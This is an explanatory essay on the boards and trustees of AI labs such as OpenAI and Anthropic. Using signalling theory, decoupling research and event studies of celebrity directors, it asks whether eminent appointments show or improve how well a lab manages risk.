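# What the boards of AI labs reveal about how well the labs manage risk

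## What does a board do, and who sits on the boards of the AI labs?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, build such models inside much larger businesses. Each company has a board of directors, a small group that oversees the chief executive. Over the past few years, some of these boards have added members including a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, and a university researcher who studies how AI systems fail. Anthropic has also set up a separate body that elects most of its directors. The members of that body now include a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

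Appointments like these might lead a lab to delay a dangerous model or spend more on testing it, or they might reassure people without changing what the lab does. To tell which, we need to know what directors ordinarily do.

### The work of a director

Shareholders normally elect the directors. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives the board authority to run the company. The board delegates nearly all of that authority to a chief executive. The board itself chooses the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. It also monitors the company by reading the accounts, questioning executives and making sure that some system exists to bring serious problems to the directors' attention. Directors also give advice, which is often why a company wants a banker or a retired general on its board. The board votes on decisions too large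 to delegate, such as issuing new shares or selling the company.

Dismissal is the strongest of these powers, but it can fail, as it did at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Its legal right to do so was never much in doubt, but the board lost because employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety.

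A lab's board does not necessarily approve the release of a new model, although this may be the decision outsiders most want directors to make. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides, although a safety committee of the board can step in. The role of Anthropic's board is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Any influence directors have over releases therefore probably comes largely from their choice of chief executive and from what that person expects them to object to.

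Both labs are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance those interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty gives directors legal cover to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does not specify how much lower.

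### Committees and information

A full board meets perhaps six or eight times a year, so it gives the detailed work to committees of three or four directors. An audit committee deals with the accounts and the outside auditors, another committee handles pay, and another finds new directors. Some companies add a risk committee to oversee the firm's risks. The board sets each committee's powers, and even committees with similar names can differ in whether they can decide a matter or only make recommendations. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has unusually strong powers on paper, since it can halt the release of a model.

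It also matters whom a committee hears from. If the head of security briefs the directors without the chief executive in the room, they may learn things that would be edited out of a slide deck.

The complaint about Altman's candour points to a weakness of all boards, their dependence on executives for information. Most directors are part-time. Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, runs the bank BNY, and Vas Narasimhan, an Anthropic director, runs the drug company Novartis. People with such jobs can give a lab only some hours a month. Executives write the papers directors read, propose most of the agenda and choose which employees present to the board. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, models a chief executive's mixed motives for informing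 the board. Telling directors more gets him better advice but also gives them better grounds for overruling him, so the tougher he expects them to be, the less reason he has to talk. In the model, a friendlier board can therefore end up knowing more than an independent one.

(An independent director is one who is not an executive and has no significant financial or personal tie to management.)

Expertise solves part of the problem. A director who has spent years testing AI systems can read a safety evaluation and notice that the testers barely tried to make the model misbehave, which a retired banker probably could not do. But even the expert depends on somebody telling the board about the evaluation and handing it over.

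### Effect, signal and selection

Suppose a lab with a respected safety researcher on its board goes five years without a serious accident. Perhaps she insisted on a test that management wanted to skip. That would be an effect, a change in the firm's behaviour that would not have happened without her. But perhaps the firm was careful long before she arrived and wanted her for the same reasons it wanted good security engineers, while she turned down two sloppier companies. The good record would then reflect selection, because firms and directors choose each other. In either case, investors and regulators may have drawn conclusions from her appointment, which would make it a signal as well.

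An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Of 200 firms, 100 are careful and 100 are careless. Each year, 10 per cent of the careful firms and 40 per cent of the careless ones have a serious incident. In this example, expert directors have no influence, but they mostly go where they are welcome, so 80 careful firms have one and only 20 careless firms do.

Among the 100 firms with an expert, we would expect 8 incidents at the careful firms and 8 at the careless ones, or 16 in total. Among the 100 firms without an expert, we would expect 2 and 32, or 34 in total. The firms with experts would have fewer than half as many incidents, even though we assumed that the experts had no effect on incidents.

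Selection can also hide a real effect. Companies sometimes look for a security expert because they have just had a breach. If this time 80 of the experts are at careless firms and 20 are at careful ones, and each expert cuts the firm's risk in half, the firms with experts have 17 incidents (16 at careless firms and 1 at careful ones). The firms without experts have 16 (8 at each kind). A simple comparison would suggest that the experts are useless, even though they halved the risk at their firms.

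An outsider can still learn something from the appointment in both cases. Someone who knew nothing about a firm would put the chance that it is careful at 50 per cent. In the first case, they should raise this to 80 per cent on hearing that the firm has an expert director, so a director who changes nothing can be decent evidence about the firm. In the second case, they should lower it to 20 per cent. The right estimate depends on why firms appoint expert directors, which they rarely explain candidly.

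Good evidence of a director's effect would be a decision that went differently because of that director, such as a release that a committee stopped against management's wishes. Without such a case, one could compare firms that gained or lost a director for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a death. Some influence would still leave no trace, because executives who expect a director to object to a plan may drop it before it reaches the board.

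The five quiet years might also be luck. Severe accidents are rare even at badly run firms, so it makes sense to distinguish a lab's risk management quality (how reliably it finds, measures and limits the harm it could cause) from whether harm has occurred yet. Risk behaviour lies between the two, and consists of releases delayed or stopped, money and staff spent on safety, limits kept, and incidents prevented or disclosed. A director's effect would most plausibly show up in this behaviour, but much of it is not public at private companies. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the companies do not have to publish very much about their governance in general.

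### Directors, trustees and advisers

News coverage often fails to distinguish between the different positions people hold at these labs. OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints, and can remove, every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that sells the products. Many people sit on both boards, which worries Aprill because for someone who helps to govern the business "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, sits only on the Foundation's board. When Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, the Foundation similarly made him a director of the nonprofit and a member of the SSC, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

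Anthropic has a single board of seven directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT's trustees elect four of the directors and advise the company's leaders on major decisions, but they do not sit on the board or hold shares in the company. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. Since Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, a company belonging to the seven co-founders has held 50.1 per cent of that vote, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. This majority in effect lets the founders choose those three directors.

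An adviser has none of these powers. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the US Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. His job is to advise senior leaders and work with governments on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security. A good adviser may well change what a company does, but this post gives Driscoll no vote on whether the chief executive stays and no duty to oversee the leaders he advises.

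Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026, a position in which he helped choose the company's directors. In August he left to become the first chief global affairs officer of the company, which those directors supervise.

The table below lists the directors and trustees. Membership changed several times during 2026, so the last column gives a month in which each person held the position. For six OpenAI directors, that month is October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and some of them may have left the board since. The names of the Anthropic directors come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, and those of the trustees come from *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

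| Person | Position | Background | Main credential | Held in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Software executive, formerly co-head of Salesforce | Business | Sept 2026 |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation director, SSC chair | Machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Technical AI safety | Nov 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation director, SSC member, observer on company board | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Technical AI safety | Nov 2026 |
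| David Vélez | Director on both boards | Founder and head of the digital bank Nubank | Business | July 2026 |
| Robin Vince | Director on both boards | Head of the bank BNY | Business | July 2026 |
| Paul Nakasone | Foundation director | Retired general, former director of the NSA | National security and cybersecurity | Oct 2025 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Foundation director | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Scientific eminence | Oct 2025 |
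| Sam Altman | Foundation director, chief executive | Technology investor and executive | Business | Oct 2025 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Foundation director | Head of Quora | Business | Oct 2025 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Foundation director | Infrastructure investor | Business | Oct 2025 |
| Nicole Seligman | Foundation director | Lawyer, former Sony executive | Business | Oct 2025 |
| **Anthropic: board** | | | | |
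| Daniela Amodei | Chair, president of the company | Co-founder | Business | Oct 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Director, chief executive | Co-founder, AI researcher | Technical AI safety | Oct 2026 |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Investor at Spark Capital | Business | Oct 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Director (trust seat) | Co-founder of Netflix | Business | Oct 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Director (trust seat) | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | Business, public office | Oct 2026 |
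| Vas Narasimhan | Director (trust seat) | Physician, head of Novartis | Business | Oct 2026 |
| Vacant | Director (trust seat) | | | Oct 2026 |
| **Anthropic: trust** | | | | |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chair of the trustees | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Nonprofit management | Oct 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Head of the Center for a New American Security | National security | Oct 2026 |
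| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Public office | Oct 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Harvard astrophysicist | Scientific eminence | Oct 2026 |
| Vacant | Trustee | | | Nov 2026 |

Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, resigned from Anthropic's board in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. As loops pointed out, the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one in practice.

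### What the credentials are credentials in

Business people outnumber everyone else on both labs' boards, which is unsurprising because directors have many duties besides overseeing the risks of dangerous models. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the arrival of Vélez and Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public, which seems right. Narasimhan's appointment is harder to interpret. Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, which gave him experience in deciding when a risky product is ready. It is uncertain whether that experience carries over to AI, because drug companies have settled trial methods and a regulator who can refuse approval, and AI labs so far have much less of either.

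A director can be an expert, with professional knowledge of the risk in question, or prestigious, valued by the firm for fame, honours or high office. The same person can be one or the other depending on the risk. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the financial crisis, and had earlier researched the Great Depression extensively. On a bank's risk committee he would be a leading expert. At an AI lab he is mainly a prestigious director, though he arguably knows better than most people what it is like when a system widely considered safe starts to fail.

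Stubbs made his name by helping to show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He is also a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. When Daniela Amodei welcomed him, she praised his record of following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". She was recommending his temperament more than his knowledge. Temperament could matter more in someone who may have to tell a successful company that it is wrong, but it is also much harder for an outsider to check.

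The directors with national security credentials have different kinds of expertise. Nakasone ran an agency that breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so he is an expert on whether a foreign state could steal a lab's models. Fontaine has worked in policy, at the National Security Council, the State Department, Congress and the Defense Policy Board. He is better placed to judge how governments will react to a new capability than whether the company's servers are secure. Neither background is much help in judging whether a model will pursue goals that its makers did not intend.

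That is a question of technical AI safety, an area where the two labs differ. OpenAI has Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department and works on making AI systems robust, and Christiano, who led alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Neither has a vote on the board of the company that trains and sells the models. This probably shields them somewhat from the commercial pressure that worries Aprill, but also distances them somewhat from discussions about the business.

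Anthropic's executives, above all Dario Amodei, hold its technical safety knowledge. Amodei did safety research before he ran a company, but an executive cannot independently oversee himself. When the trust was new, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who had advised Anthropic on it, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics. Christiano was a trustee until April 2024. Anthropic's S-1 filing still put AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, but none of the four trustees in office in the month of the filing had made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the labs closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is fair on credentials alone. A defender could reply that Anthropic already employs many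 safety researchers and needs trustees with the nerve to pick directors who will listen to them.

The larger companies have made some similar appointments. Amazon added Keith Alexander, another former director of the NSA, to its board in 2020, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng in 2024. Ng is a leading expert on AI but has long dismissed fears that it could cause a catastrophe, so expertise in AI doesn't guarantee concern about its dangers. Alphabet added Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, in 2019. Microsoft added Penny Pritzker, a former Secretary of Commerce, in 2017. Meta added Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, in 2025 and hired her as its president within a year, much as Anthropic did with Cuéllar. The boards of Meta and SpaceX cannot realistically dismiss their chief executives, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control the shareholder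 votes that elect the directors.

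## When is appointing a well-known director a credible signal?

A careless lab would like a famous general or central banker on its board at least as much as a careful lab would. If both can easily get one, outsiders learn nothing from the appointment about which kind of lab made it. The appointment is informative only if something deters the careless lab from making it.

Economists usually approach this problem through a model of education. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell strong workers from weak ones before hiring them but can see how much schooling they have had. A strong worker produces 2 and a weak one produces 1. Schooling does not make either more productive. The burden of each unit of schooling, counting both effort and money, is 1 for a weak worker and 0.5 for a strong one.

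Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A strong worker spends 0.75 to get 1.5 units and is left with 1.25, which is more than the 1 he would get without schooling. A weak worker would spend 1.5 and be left with 0.5, so he gets no schooling. The employer's guess that workers with schooling are strong is therefore right, even though nobody learned anything useful at school. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would work. Below 1, weak workers would get the schooling too, and above 2, even strong workers would not.

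A signal separates labs that manage risk well from labs that manage it badly when the good labs lose less by sending it than a good reputation is worth to them, and the bad labs lose more. The signal therefore depends on the difference between what good and bad labs lose. A director's fee is about the same for any lab, so paying even a large one doesn't create that difference.

Spence also found outcomes in which everyone pays for schooling and the employer learns nothing from it. If half the workers are worth 1 and half are worth 2, an average worker is worth 1.5. An employer who assumes that anyone without schooling is weak and anyone with it is average will therefore offer 1 without schooling and 1.5 with it, so both kinds of worker will spend up to 0.5 on schooling. Spence called such requirements "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Eminent directors could become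 a similar prerequisite if every frontier lab appointed them to avoid looking reckless, and their presence would then not show which labs manage risk well.

The employer in the model learns how good each worker is some time after hiring them, and can correct mistaken beliefs before the next round of hiring. People judging AI labs get much less of this feedback, because there are only a handful of labs and severe accidents are rare. They could believe for years that a distinguished board indicates a careful company without seeing good evidence for or against it.

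### The price of a veto

To apply the condition to a board, suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any lab, because it helps the lab raise money, hire researchers and get along with regulators. Giving an eminent director a seat without power costs the lab 1, mostly in fees and executives' time. Careful and careless labs would both gain 9 from the appointment, so both make it, and outsiders learn nothing from it. Once outsiders realise this, they will treat a lab with an eminent director as average. If half of all labs are careful, an average reputation is worth about 5, which is still more than 1, so neither kind of lab has a reason to stop.

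Now let the director block releases, and let each block cost the lab 30 in lost revenue and in ground lost to competitors. A careful lab expects her to block 1 release in 20, so for any given release the power costs it 1.5 on average. A careless lab expects her to block 1 in 2, which costs it 15. The careful lab gains 8.5 by appointing her and the careless lab would lose 5, so only the careful lab does it. (Adding the 1 for the seat itself changes nothing.)

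If management can overrule 80 per cent of the blocks, the expected costs fall to 0.3 and 3, so both labs appoint her again and the signal fails. It fails whenever management can overrule more than a third of the blocks, because the veto then costs the careless lab less than 10 and the lab will grant it. A director could therefore win most of her disputes with management, and her appointment would still be no evidence that the lab is careful.

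The table adds some other changes to the same example.

| Situation | Value of a safe reputation | Cost to careful lab | Cost to careless lab | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat without power | 10 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Director can block releases | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | Careful lab only |
| Management overrules 80% of blocks | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | Both |
| Lenient director, who blocks 1 release in 50 at the careful lab and 1 in 5 at the careless one | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | Both |
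| Reputation matters more, for example before a sale of shares | 20 | 1.5 | 15 | Both |
| Each block costs 250 instead of 30 | 10 | 12.5 | 125 | Neither |

A lab usually has a say in who gets the veto, so a careless lab can create the power and then give it to someone agreeable. Outsiders therefore have to judge the person as well as the power. A record of having been difficult somewhere else may be better evidence than a prize that a director would use the veto.

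The row on reputation complicates the interpretation of appointments made in 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and OpenAI seemed to be preparing to. A company in that position gains more than usual from looking safe, so it will accept drawbacks that would have deterred it a year earlier, and the same appointment is weaker evidence of how well it manages risk.

As models become more valuable, a lab loses more by blocking one, and in the last row even the careful lab will not grant the power to block. Patell and Guest (2026) describe a similar problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, their paper on how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. A penalty that looks heavy to a country today may look trivial once that country has gained an overwhelming advantage, which they call the power shift problem. Similarly, a lab that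 promised in 2024 to obey a safety committee might find the promise much harder to keep when the model is worth a hundred times as much.

Two more of Patell and Guest's arguments apply to labs. The first is that signalling models normally assume the sender's character stays the same, but governments and the people in them change. Labs also replace their chief executives, and those who stay can change their minds, so a power that the board can repeal by a vote may last only as long as the intentions behind it. The second is that an aggressive state may gain more than a peaceful one from looking peaceful, since it has plans that a preventive attack would ruin. I expect something similar of labs, because close scrutiny would reveal more problems at a careless one. If a safe reputation is worth 20 to the careless lab and 10 to the careful one, the careless lab still gains overall from accepting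 a veto that loses it 15.

### Four ways for a signal to cost something

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and new technology, applied signalling theory to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report sorts costly signals into four mechanisms, which come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by the political scientist Kai Quek. Quek classified signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The table gives an AI example of each mechanism from the report and a rough equivalent on a board.

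| Mechanism | What the sender pays | Example from AI | Equivalent on a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A price later, but only for breaking its word | Public commitments to test models | A public promise that no model ships without a safety committee's consent |
| Sunk costs | A price now, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | The search for a director, and the loss of a seat that a more useful ally could have filled |
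| Installment costs | A price later, whatever happens | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | A committee that needs staff and executives' time every year |
| Reducible costs | A price now, which later conduct can win back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | A testing team that reports to an expert director, and pays off only if the lab acts on its findings |

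Most of what a lab spends on an ordinary appointment is a small sunk cost. Sunk costs don't change later incentives, so once the lab has paid the recruiters, it has just as much reason to rush out a model as before.

The veto in the example above is a case of tying hands, because the lab loses something only when the director rejects a model it brings forward. But the lab may be able to remove the veto, since boards generally set the powers of their own committees and can change them. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible. A veto that neither management nor the board could repeal would come close to one.

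Installment costs have a related weakness, Quek noted, because the sender may stop paying. A lab can give its safety committee ten staff this year and two the next. Reducible costs look more promising for boards, at least in principle. A careful lab recovers what it spends on an expert's testing team by fixing the problems the team finds, while a careless lab ignores the team's reports and recovers nothing. Spence's condition requires this kind of difference, but the sums are probably too small to deter a rich company.

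Quek also tested how people respond to the four mechanisms, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried no cost for X, or a cost of 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, only the high cost made the threat more believable than no cost did. Reducible costs made it more believable even when they were low.

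If investors and regulators reacted in the same way, an appointment for which a lab gave up little would reassure hardly anyone. But the participants knew exactly what the sender had given up to send the signal. When a four-star general joins a lab's board, outsiders have to guess whether the lab gave up anything to get him. The experiments also measured belief, so they cannot show whether the people who found a signal convincing were right to believe it.

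The third case study in the CSET report concerns the release of language models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a long account of the model's risks and of how the company had tested for them. Researchers received it well. As a signal of commitment to safety it did less well, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and had alarmed competitors into speeding up or bypassing their own safety reviews. Google created a "green lane" to get products out faster. The case study contrasts this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable, and so gave up revenue. It classes the loss as an installment cost. (The comparison led to a quarrel inside OpenAI, since Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on the company's board.)

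Dario Amodei has since said that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is a much larger loss than any director's fee, although Amodei has an interest in how it sounds. Outsiders in 2023 would also have struggled to tell whether a company was waiting out of caution or was not ready to launch. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and the delay seems a good example of why that matters.

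The system card is the closer parallel to a board appointment. By most accounts it was sincere, but a bigger decision by the same company overshadowed it. If a lab appoints a new safety director while halving the time it spends on testing, the cut is better evidence of how it manages risk than the appointment is.

### What the director has to lose

A well-known director also risks her reputation by joining a lab's board, which can make her appointment informative even if the lab gives up very little.

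*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) explains why outside directors would bother to supervise managers. Outside directors approve managers' proposals and monitor the results, which the paper calls control. Most of them have important jobs elsewhere, and they use their directorships to show other employers that they are good at this work. Fama and Jensen considered this signal credible when the company pays directors little and a breakdown in control would badly damage the directors' value in the job market.

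Suppose a director values her reputation at 100. She sees a 1 per cent chance of a disgrace that would destroy it at a careful lab and a 15 per cent chance at a careless one, so she would want at least 1 in compensation to join the careful lab and 15 to join the careless one. If looking safe is worth 10 to a lab, only the careful lab will pay her enough to join. Her acceptance therefore distinguishes the two labs as well as the veto did, even though she has no power over releases.

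The appointment is a credible signal only if the director can tell which labs manage risk well before she joins one. She will know more than the public does, but much of her information will come from the executives who are recruiting her. Generous pay also undermines the signal. A grant of shares potentially worth a fortune could offset the 15 for many people, and it would make her richer each time the lab released a successful model. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, which at least removes that incentive.

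The 1983 argument is also harder to apply to the AI labs because they are harder to take over. Fama and Jensen expected hostile takeovers, in which a bidder buys up the shares and replaces the board, to expose failed directors. Nobody can do this to OpenAI's company, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors, and it would be difficult at Anthropic, where the trust and the founders' votes determine who sits on the board. A director's failure at these labs would have to come out through an accident, a lawsuit or a leak.

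Whether concern for her reputation leads a director to monitor a lab depends on how likely she is to be blamed for a disaster. Suppose that blame would do her 100 units of harm, and that close oversight would cut the chance of a disaster during her term from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Suppose also that the time and strained relations involved in oversight would do her 3 units of harm. If the public would certainly blame her for a disaster, oversight reduces the expected harm from blame by 5 units, so she benefits overall. If the chance of blame is only one in four, the reduction is 1.25 units and she is better off without close oversight. By this reasoning, the chair of a safety committee has more reason to investigate than one of ten ordinary directors. An AI safety researcher also has more at stake than an economist, because a safety failure would damage her standing in her own field and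 she would find it hard to claim that she had not understood the briefing.

Some directors will investigate out of conscience, whatever the effect on their careers, but outsiders have no good way to tell in advance which ones.

Concern for their reputation can also discourage directors from speaking up. The executives of other companies help to decide who gets the next board seat, and they may not want someone known for making trouble. Fama and Jensen considered it natural for managers to nominate outside directors when a company's controls work well, because managers know which skills the board lacks, but when the controls work badly, this practice lets managers choose their own supervisors. After a director has approved something that turns out to be a mistake, her reputation depends on the mistake staying hidden, so she shares management's interest in hiding it.

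A well-known director can also leave. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz found in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017) that after an independent director left unexpectedly, companies did worse and were more likely to restate their accounts and face shareholder lawsuits. One explanation is that directors foresee trouble and leave to protect their reputations. If so, a surprise departure gives outsiders useful information, but it also removes a monitor when the company most needs one.

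A threat to resign can do more good than a resignation. If a famous director would resign and say publicly why, and the lab would lose 30 as a result, then a careless lab that expects to provoke her half the time faces the same expected loss of 15 as it did under the veto. Her fame strengthens the threat, because an unknown professor's resignation would get less news coverage. But directors often find it hard to say publicly why they left. They owe the company confidentiality and often want to stay on good terms with it, so their statements tend to mention other commitments and wish everyone well.

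### Respected forms and unchanged practice

Signalling theory treats an appointment as a company's deliberate attempt to convince outsiders of something. In a sociological account that assumes less calculation, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations often adopt a structure because people expect a proper organisation to have one. Adopting it brings legitimacy and resources, and makes the organisation more likely to survive, whether or not it improves the work. Where the structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation "decouples" them, keeping the structure formally in place while working as before.

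Symbolic oversight follows the accepted forms but does not test what management says. At an AI lab, it might be a safety committee that meets every quarter, hears a presentation, asks a few questions and approves the minutes. Nobody lies to the committee, and each model is released on the date the product team had planned. The executives may sincerely believe in the committee. They may have set it up because their lawyers recommended one and their competitors had one, without anyone working out what outsiders would infer from it.

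The review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes how this reinforces itself. The more organisations conform to an expectation, the stronger it becomes and the more alike they become. Spence's model can also lead, through a different mechanism, to every firm displaying the same credential and nobody learning anything from it.

The best-known evidence of decoupling in large companies concerns executive pay. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many companies adopted plans that were supposed to tie chief executives' pay to long-run results, then made little or no use of them, especially where the chief executive was powerful relative to the board. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), they found that investors tended to react favourably to such plans even when the company did not implement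 them. The second finding is more worrying for AI labs because it suggests that experienced investors with money at stake can reward a company for adopting a formal measure without checking whether the company puts it into practice.

Unlike an unused pay plan, though, a director with formal powers can decide to start using them, for example after reading something alarming in the newspaper. A committee set up for show can also start doing real oversight after a change of membership or a bad scare. Decoupling is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a structure is working now than to think it never will.

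AI companies have left gaps between their promises and their visible practice. Sixteen of them made voluntary commitments to the White House, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in 2024. Researchers later scored the companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight of these commitments, and the average score was 54 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of them may have protected their weights well without disclosing it, but a promise only weakly constrains a company if outsiders cannot check whether it was kept.

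The two theories require different evidence. If a lab is signalling in Spence's sense, it should be enough to read the committee's charter and work out how much the powers it grants would disadvantage a careless company. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the charter may accurately state powers that do not work in practice, like the veto that management quietly overrules four times out of five. An outsider would then need to know how often the committee has asked for more testing, whether it has ever delayed a release, and what happened to the people who brought it bad news.

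### Informative directors and influential ones

A director who changes nothing can still be good evidence about a lab, just as schooling in Spence's model sorts workers without teaching them anything. In the veto example, the director would block half of the careless lab's releases but only one in twenty of the careful lab's, so the careless lab won't appoint her. The drawback is that when the signal works well, powerful directors join the companies where they have the least to do.

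An appointment can also change a lab's behaviour without being a credible signal. Any lab could appoint a director without a veto, so outsiders learn nothing from the appointment. But the chief executive may listen to her, and she may privately persuade him to hold a model back for two more weeks of testing. Neither of them has much reason to announce the delay, and if the company had not yet published a release date, outsiders will see an ordinary launch.

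## What happens to a firm that appoints a prestigious director?

Economists have studied the appointment of sports stars, politicians, knights and celebrated chief executives as directors by measuring how listed companies' share prices react to the news. These reactions can happen within minutes and are easier for outsiders to study than a director's private conversations with a chief executive. Economists have usually found that shareholders gain a little in the first few days, but they disagree about whether the gain lasts. They have mostly measured prices and profits, which may be poor guides to how a company handles danger to other people.

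### What a share price can measure

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had without the announcement. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual steps. The researcher chooses an event window, often from the day before the announcement to the day after, and uses earlier trading data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The expected return is α + β × the market's return, where α is the share's own drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

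Suppose a company has a β of 0.84 and an α close to zero. If the market rises by 1 per cent over the three days, we would expect the company's shares to rise by 0.84 per cent. If they rise by 1.34 per cent, the abnormal return is 0.5 per cent. That would mean little for a single company, because other news also moves its shares, but averaging over hundreds of appointments cancels out much of this noise.

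The method relies on investors judging the news sensibly and quickly. It also measures only the part of the news they did not expect. If investors already thought an appointment was 60 per cent likely and expect it to add 1 per cent to the company's value, the announcement raises the share price by only 0.4 per cent.

The share price may rise because investors expect the new director to improve the company. It may also rise because they take her willingness to join as evidence that the company was already better than they had thought, in which case the price rises even if she never changes anything. An event study cannot easily separate these two causes.

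Longer windows allow time for a director's work to show up in results, but Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, warn that only the short-window tests are reliable. An error of 0.02 percentage points a day in the expected return adds up to only 0.06 points over three days, but over three years, or about 750 trading days, it adds up to 15 points, more than most directors could plausibly be worth.

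### Celebrities on the board

Ferris, Kim and colleagues studied about 700 appointments of celebrities to the boards of American companies between 1985 and 2006 in *Reaching for the stars* (2011). Companies that appointed celebrities did better for their shareholders over the following one, two and three years. The researchers had expected celebrities to be a waste of a seat, according to a *Wall Street Journal* blog post, *The Human Victory Cigar* (2010).

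Many of these celebrities knew little about the business. One was the golfer Nancy Lopez, a director of the jam maker J.M. Smucker. Politicians, including Condoleezza Rice and Donald Rumsfeld, made up almost a quarter of the sample, according to the University of Missouri's *Appointing Celebrities Without Business Experience to Corporate Boards Adds Value* (2010). Shareholders did well whether or not the celebrity had relevant experience. When celebrities and ordinary directors had similar relevant experience, the companies with celebrities still had higher returns after two and three years.

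Ferris and his colleagues proposed visibility as the explanation. After a celebrity joined, analysts revised their forecasts for the company more often, and more large investors bought its shares. A company that more people follow can attract more buyers, which raises the share price whether or not the celebrity reads the board papers.

The long-run returns are also the kind of evidence that Kothari and Warner distrust, and companies that can attract a former secretary of state may have been heading for good years anyway. Ferris wanted to find out next how active celebrity directors were, and whether other directors spoke up less once someone like Bill Clinton had joined the board. For a lab, whether directors speak up could matter more than the share price, because a famous general who knows a lot about foreign spies might make a less famous colleague reluctant to raise a worry about the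 models.

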